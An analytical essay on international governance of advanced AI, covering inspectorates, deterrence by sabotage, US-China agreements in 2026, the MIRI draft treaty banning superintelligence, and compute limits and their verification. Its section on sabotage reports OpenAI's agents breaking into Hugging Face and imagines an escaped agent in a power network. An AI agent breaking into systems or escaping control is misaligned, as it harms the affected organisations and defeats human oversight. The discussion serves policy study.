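The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works to build trust between states. It publishes nuclear safety standards, and its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Ho and colleagues propose an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which could set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance. If inspections raised each government's confidence in the other from 50 to 70 percent, both would have reason to stop racing at an extinction risk of 50 percent.

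An AI inspectorate would need agreed standards and access to data centres. Models are harder to track than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and count, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since they are scarce and hard to make.

The political differences are probably harder to overcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from acquiring them, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the strongest states first. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each have a veto. The system failed even against North Korea, a much weaker state, which expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

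*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes relying on trade instead. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

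Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for national regulators, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries whose regulators don't meet them. Trade penalties would reduce what a state gained by racing alone. At a risk of 10 percent, they would have to reduce that gain by more than 30 to make mutual restraint stable.

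But customs officers usually cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a telephone, whereas an airline has to land its aircraft where officials can see them. The penalty would also be weakest against China and the United States, where it mattered most, because most countries could refuse trade with a small state but not with either of them. And the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could earn a certificate for its companies while racing to develop AI in a military laboratory.

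### Building AI together

States could also pool some of the work. European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to share machines that few of them could afford alone. Ho and colleagues propose a similar AI Safety Project, which would do only safety research and have large amounts of computing power and access to the leading models. They worry that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, and that companies would refuse access to protect their secrets.

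In the two-state example, better safety research can leave both states better or worse off. Suppose it cuts the risk from 50 to 10 percent. If the states were going to race anyway, each now gets 45 instead of 25. But if fear of the danger was holding them back, racing becomes tempting again and each could fall from 60 to 45. Given how fast companies are racing now, the gain seems more likely than the loss.

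A laboratory that built frontier models itself would be much less like CERN. Particle physicists publish their results, which have little immediate commercial or military value. The member states of an AI laboratory would have to decide who could use a model, who could copy it and what to do if one of them wanted it for its armed forces.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI, and member states would ban everyone else from doing so. This would remove the pressure to race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, because the consortium would have no competitors.

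MAGIC would also require the leaders in AI to hand over their most valuable technology. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. China might well ask what American companies could keep while MAGIC was being set up, and American companies would ask why they should give up anything before China did.

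The consortium would also hold extraordinary power, and because it would have no competitors, outsiders would have little to compare its decisions with. It would have more time to solve the alignment problem, but might still fail.

### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot agree might still restrain each other by making threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

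Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has reason to stop a rival that is close to superintelligence. The rival might dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone might die if it doesn't. Data centres are also hard to defend. If both sides understand this, neither will make an open bid for dominance. The three authors think roughly this situation already exists.

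They describe a ladder of increasingly severe responses:

1. A state spies on its rival's AI projects.
2. Its hackers or agents inside the project secretly spoil training runs.
3. It openly launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. It destroys data centres with physical attacks.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that a limited response does not come as a surprise and set off a war. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and make each country less dependent on foreign chips.

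In the two-state example, sabotage would reduce what a state could expect from racing alone. If a sabotaged racer ended up with 30 and the extinction risk were 10 percent, sabotage would have to succeed more than half the time to make racing alone worse than holding back.

In their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent. A government can usually detect a missile launch, but it can see little of a rival's AI research. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the model inside it has just become much better at research. Sabotaging a training run might also delay the rival by only a few weeks, and developers can keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

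It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI already does much of the research at leading companies, and a company's bid for superintelligence may have no clear starting date. If a government draws the line at current practice, its rival has already crossed it, but sabotage may come too late if the government waits until the danger is obvious.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They could reply that deterrence does not require certainty, because a government that merely suspects its rival would attack has a reason to be careful. This is true of a government deciding whether to race, but uncertainty also makes the other government more likely to attack a project that was no threat.

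The most worrying problem is that sabotage might start a war. Suppose that sabotage always worked and put both states back at 60, but had some chance of starting a war as bad as extinction. A state facing a lone racer could instead join the race, which is worth 45 at an extinction risk of 10 percent. Sabotage is then the better choice if the chance of such a war is below 25 percent. The threat of sabotage is therefore credible, but partly because a government might accept a chance of catastrophe up to two and a half times as large as the one it was trying to prevent.

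AI accidents could also look like sabotage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could convince the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack. An escaped agent inside a Chinese power company's network would look a lot like the third step on the ladder.

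Even successful deterrence would mainly gain time, because threats between governments do nothing to solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field.

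### What the United Nations has set up

The UN has created a modest version of the scientific body. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity. The panel is supposed to summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

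The annual report avoids the IPCC's slowest feature, but the panel cannot make companies hand over evidence, and the Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Both cover only civilian AI, so they leave out the military competition that drives much of the race.

The United States has not accepted even this much. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. Agreement between the United States and China therefore depends mostly on direct talks.

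### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping made their main commitments in Washington in September 2026, when they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The Chinese government still calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The American name is therefore weak evidence that the talks concern systems more capable than people.

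An incident channel falls under what Maas and Villalobos call stabilisation and emergency response. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It gave each side a quick way to explain itself, though it removed no warheads. An AI channel could do the same after an AI agent escaped, which would make accidental escalation less likely even if both countries kept racing.

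Much depends on details that the governments have not published. InfoCom's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the September announcement gave no start date and left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), two days before the leaders met again there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

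Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised expectations for that meeting in a speech on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In China's official account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

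The clearest result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. Bessent's wording also leaves unclear whether a person has to make the decision or only approve a machine's recommendation.

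On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change of tone, since he had argued that regulation would help China, but he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Subject | What the leaders accepted | What they left out |
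| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | A direct channel for alerts | A public definition of an incident, and what must follow an alert |
| Military use | Human involvement in major operations, on Bessent's account | A written commitment |
| Rules for AI | "Joint guardrails", on Trump's account | Their content, timetable and enforcement |
| The race | Continued dialogue | Any limit on training or capability, and any inspection |

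The United States refused to slow down. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also ruled out opening American AI to China because he believed the United States was ahead by at least a year. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip sales and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

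China did not publicly promise to slow its own developers either. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, but that does not commit China to a limit on how capable its models may become. Beijing has not accepted the chip restrictions, and its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

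Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing that happened there suggests he was wrong.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chip restrictions have two opposing effects. They can widen the American lead, which would let the leader take more precautions, but they probably also increase enmity, which would push it to take fewer. A wider lead also improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to take precautions, and Trump has mostly cited the lead as a reason not to slow down.

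## A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

A treaty prohibiting superintelligence would require far more of the United States and China than an incident channel would. Both would have to stop training more capable general models and let each other check that they had stopped.

In 2023, Andrea Miotti, who also co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, and Akash Wasil drafted an early version of such a treaty, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its main provision was a worldwide ban on using more than an agreed amount of computation to develop an AI system. States would also negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap.

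In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people soon signed the statement. It did not specify a threshold, an inspector or a penalty, which probably made it easier to sign.

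A month later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft agreement of fifteen articles, with notes on the precedent for each. It is the most detailed of these proposals and shows what a prohibition would involve.

### How the draft agreement would work

Each member would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. Since nobody knows when AI becomes too dangerous, the draft stops development early. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and requires members to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres.

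An Executive Council would set policy. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, supervise permitted training and update the technical rules. Its director-general could lower the training limit immediately if he or she judged it too high, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Medium-sized training runs, including those in other countries such as France, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

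Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI. It is weak when the two leaders, the United States and China, are in dispute. If American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese training run, China could apparently block any finding against itself, and the United States would have to decide alone what to do.

Better training methods would steadily weaken the limit on computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a training run of size *C* would therefore achieve what had once taken

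*C* × 3^*t*.

After five years the gain is about 240-fold, so a run at the permitted limit would match one that previously needed 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left a similar gap. It capped battleships, so navies competed by building large cruisers, which it limited in size but not in number.

The draft therefore restricts research too. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the restricted research includes work on more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body could monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. Research on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments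 could realistically interview them and set up protected channels for whistleblowers.

Under the 2025 draft, people could keep using existing models. This makes the agreement easier to accept, and nobody could recall models with published weights anyway. But Scher and colleagues warn that once a system can do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people use it as well as ban training. Amodei's account of 2026, in which AI was helping to build its own successors, suggests that the world is near or past that point. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict some uses of current models.

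Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after everything else had failed, members could attack the project with cyber operations or military force. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, minimise harm to bystanders and end the attack once the project stopped.

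MIRI does not expect governments to agree to all of this at once. In its plan, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits, jointly test ways to verify them and bring in other countries. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but Trump and Xi have not announced the first stage's promise on cyberattacks.

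The halt would last until development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have spent years solving problems, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and the world has good controls on misuse and a single, closely monitored development project. The first condition may be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers could keep studying existing models, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in stronger ones.

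They acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. An authoritarian government could abuse some of the new powers. The agreement could also break down. Leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might have to choose between relying on the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

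### Why prohibit instead of regulate?

Licensing is useful only if officials can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how to align one and tests on weaker systems might miss the worst failures. They accept that bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technology, but treat superintelligence as an exception.

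Someone who prefers licensing could accept all of this and reply that a regulator could refuse every application until the science improved, then begin approving them without a new treaty. This is a good reply within one country, if the regulator can resist pressure. It is weaker between rival countries, because each government would have to trust the other's officials to judge a complicated safety argument, and those officials would know that a refusal might give their rival the lead. Foreign inspectors have a better chance of establishing whether a data centre has carried out a forbidden training run.

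Another alternative is a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it might not be trustworthy. They also concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. Governments would probably accept a five-year pause far more readily than one lasting several decades.

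### The British bill

A country could also ban superintelligence at home first and seek a treaty afterwards. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Miotti, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg.

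Under ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence in the United Kingdom could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and would normally have to order the model destroyed.

The draft also covers what it calls precursors. The home secretary would have to require developers to take precautions against models becoming materially better at hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or developing dangerous technologies, unless a person was meaningfully in control. Intentionally automating AI research would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence. This ban is much stricter than Amodei's waiting period, and the draft has no exemption for safety research.

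The home secretary would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold a ministerial meeting about it at least twice a year. The diplomacy would matter more than the domestic ban, because the offences cover only work done in the United Kingdom. That would include some of Google DeepMind's research in London, but nothing that American or Chinese companies did entirely in their own countries.

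The bill will probably fail. The government will not support it but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without government backing, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that such bills very rarely become law. MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue.

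### Would governments sign?

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

Supporters answer that governments refuse a treaty because they do not yet believe in the danger. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing superintelligence. If the system would be uncontrollable, this is true even of the state that builds it. MIRI adds that political support often appears suddenly, for example after a near miss.

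More than 125 British lawmakers support a campaign to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, Fortune (2026) reports, and Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But recognising a threat commits a politician to much less than supporting a ban does. The attack on Hugging Face was roughly the kind of near miss that the treaty's supporters have in mind, but it did not persuade the American or Chinese government to limit training.

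Governments sometimes ban a weapon early, as they did in 1995 when they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people. But they lost very little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas many governments think AI will determine which countries are rich and powerful.

A treaty without the main AI powers would not delay superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would find it awkward to accept Taiwan as a member of the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan allows international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

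Even willing governments negotiate slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union spent nine years, on and off, negotiating the START treaty of 1991, which cut their nuclear arsenals. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a treaty that took that long would arrive too late.

### Liberty and lost benefits

Officials would enforce the draft treaty by tracking researchers, inspecting training code and data, and deciding which ideas people could investigate. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but reply that governments already do it in a few dangerous fields. Since 1946, for example, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The comparison is imperfect because this information has few civilian uses, while better training methods could improve translation, medicine and most other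 things people do with software.

Scher and colleagues also argue that the present race is worse for liberty. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, between one and ten people might hold unprecedented power. That is a serious danger, but it is a better argument for public control of AI than for a ban. A licensing authority could refuse to let a company keep such a system to itself.

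How much the world would lose would depend on how long the halt lasted and how much narrow AI could do. The technical body could approve even very large training runs for medicine or self-driving cars. Patients would lose little if most new cures came from specialised systems, but a delay of decades could lead to a great many deaths if most came from general systems able to do science on their own.

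The British draft raises a more ordinary worry about liberty. An engineer could face a life sentence for letting an AI system choose and run a substantial series of experiments on training methods without approving each important stage in advance, even if the models were small. Courts would presumably be lenient, but a researcher would have to rely on their leniency.

### Could enforcement start a war?

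A treaty that authorises military action could lead a government to attack a rival's data centre because it was mistaken about what the rival was training there. An American-led coalition made a similar mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq largely on the grounds that the country was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for months without finding any stockpiles, and the coalition found none either.

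MIRI replies that the danger of war exists even without a treaty, because a government may attack a rival it believes is about to build superintelligence. Deterrence by sabotage depends on that threat. The agreement would let governments demand an explanation within five days, request an inspection at short notice or impose sanctions before resorting to force. It would also define in advance what counts as a violation, which deterrence leaves dangerously vague.

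This is a good reason to prefer a treaty to unregulated sabotage, but it is less persuasive to anyone who thinks governments would leave each other's data centres alone without a treaty. Military force is also a believable threat mainly against weak states. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither would readily bomb the other over a training run. The two countries closest to superintelligence would therefore have the least to fear from enforcement.

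### Can a law define superintelligence?

In January 2026 the British government told the House of Lords that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In a debate three days later, a speaker pointed out that superhuman AI already exists in narrow fields, giving the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). A law that banned any AI better than people at a task would be far too broad, because it would cover AlphaFold, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

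Both recent drafts therefore define superintelligence by the damage it could do. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, defines it as AI with superhuman abilities that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The British draft uses a much broader definition: a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. An agent that could break into police computers and hide the evidence might meet the British definition without being a superintelligence in any usual sense. The MIRI definition is as hard to test for safely as the similar one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

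Both drafts therefore ban earlier steps as well.

| Text | What it would ban | What would count as a breach before superintelligence exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty, 2023 | Developing AI above a global compute cap | Exceeding the cap |
| Public statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not specified |
| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | Developing superintelligence, and listed steps towards it | Unauthorised training above the limit, or prohibited research |
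| British draft bill, 2026 | Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly | Automating AI research, or deliberately or recklessly improving skills such as hacking |

The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector would not have to prove what the finished system could have done.

A speaker in the Lords debate noted that British law on embryo research works in a similar way (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In 1984, when laboratories could not yet keep human embryos alive for 14 days, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos older than that. Parliament could adopt the rule without agreeing on when a human life begins. Unlike the 14-day limit, whose meaning has not changed, a FLOP limit permits more capable systems each year.

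A clear limit also bans many harmless models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the MIRI limit, and none had caused a catastrophe. Anyone training a similar model would need a special exemption.

### What earlier weapons treaties achieved

Scher and colleagues cite many arms control treaties, but warn that a precedent shows only that governments can agree to something, not that it will work. The clearest failure is the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth in 1992. Without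 inspections, a ban on superintelligence would likewise restrain mainly the governments that intended to comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspectors have more trouble finding weapons that a government hides. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but its air force used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's country at short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Accusing another government is politically risky, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. The MIRI draft also includes challenge inspections, but the chemical weapons record suggests that it should rely more on routine inspections, which don't require an accusation.

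The Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and in 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, and during that time the other members could remove the departing state's capacity to build superintelligence, though a state that wanted to build it would have little reason to cooperate.

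Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is a tolerable result because a government can own a bomb for decades without using it. If Scher and colleagues are right, a superintelligence could escape its makers' control soon after they built it, so a treaty would fail if even one country built one.

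## Compute limits and how compliance would be checked

Inspectors enforcing a ban on superintelligence need something they can measure before anyone builds it. Most proposals would measure computing power, or compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and these chips are expensive, hard to make and easy to count. Better data and algorithms also improve AI, but people can copy both almost without trace.

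Very few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML can build, and two or three firms make most of the specialized memory the chips need. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

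### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft divides training runs into three bands:

| Training compute | Rule | Models of that size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Small research models |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run, and inspectors must approve it | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24; DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, 5 × 10^24; Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 |

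A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of any model that existed before the treaty, including the four in the last row, which anyone can download. In the middle band, developers would have to hand over their code, give inspectors supervised access to their data, and use only training methods on an approved list.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. The H100 went on sale in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

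The 16-chip limit is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that training uses 40 percent of that speed. Sixteen chips then manage

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic that runs about twice as fast, which shortens the times to 7.3 days and two years.

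On either calculation, the owner of a small cluster could do a run that requires approval without getting it, but a banned run would take a very long time. The limit on further training of old models is much weaker. Sixteen chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about six months on the first set of assumptions and in 73 days on the second.

### How a fixed limit ages

The limit on training weakens as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, a run at the limit matches one ten times as large today after

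ln 10 / ln *g* years.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and other researchers that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, in about 2.1 years, 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to deal with the fact that tests of AI wear out, often within a year or two, because new models get nearly everything right. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. They then assumed that capability, *C*, rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

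*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in a generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

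exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This figure is very uncertain. The first Llama generation alone gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. With statistical error included, the factor could be anything from 1, which means no progress, to 50. When they looked at the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

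Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Time until 10^24 FLOP buys what 10^25 buys today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 4.3 years |
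| 3-fold | Language models, 2024 estimate | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Most capable models, 2025 estimate | 1.3 years |
| 9-fold | Models with the best methods, 2025 estimate | 1 year |
| 50-fold | Top of the 2025 range | 7 months |

A limit that becomes outdated this quickly could still be useful for a while. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so at threefold annual progress a permitted run would match it in under three years, and GPT-4 was not close to being able to end civilisation. Matching a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP would take 6.3 years at threefold annual progress and 3.9 years at sixfold. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and no fixed compute limit would remain effective for that long.

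The real speed of progress under a treaty might be quite different. Researchers made past improvements while free to run large experiments, which a ban would end. But AI systems now do much more of the research than they did in 2025. Ho and colleagues also assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they have too little data to test this. Progress can come in jumps, too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

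The 16-chip limit would also protect less as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, governments would have to lower the limit to about five chips after one year and about one chip after two and a half years to keep the same level of protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together with threefold progress in algorithms, this would cut the cost of training a model to a given ability almost fourfold a year.

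Eventually home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Few governments would accept such limits without a way to check on their rivals. Work on how to do this is recent. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit discussed which rules governments could enforce on large-scale AI training, and in July 2025 Ben Harack and colleagues published a report on verifying international AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into confirming that declared data centres are doing what their owners claim and confirming that nobody is using undeclared ones. Both checks matter because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker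 one.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their methods might therefore detect a national programme to build a frontier model but not help enforce a 16-chip limit.

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, because these could break the rules fastest. The times below use their assumptions.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
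| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most AI chips are in relatively few buildings, so authorities could register the majority of them quickly, but small clusters would be harder to find. The draft's main text gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above 16 chips, while the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest. A cluster of just under 100 chips could finish a banned run in about four months, well within those two years.

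Several ways of finding large data centres already exist. Owners would have to report their chips, and officials could compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the buildings, electrical substations and waste heat of a site with more than 10,000 chips. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need about 7 megawatts before cooling. Other industries also use that much power, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

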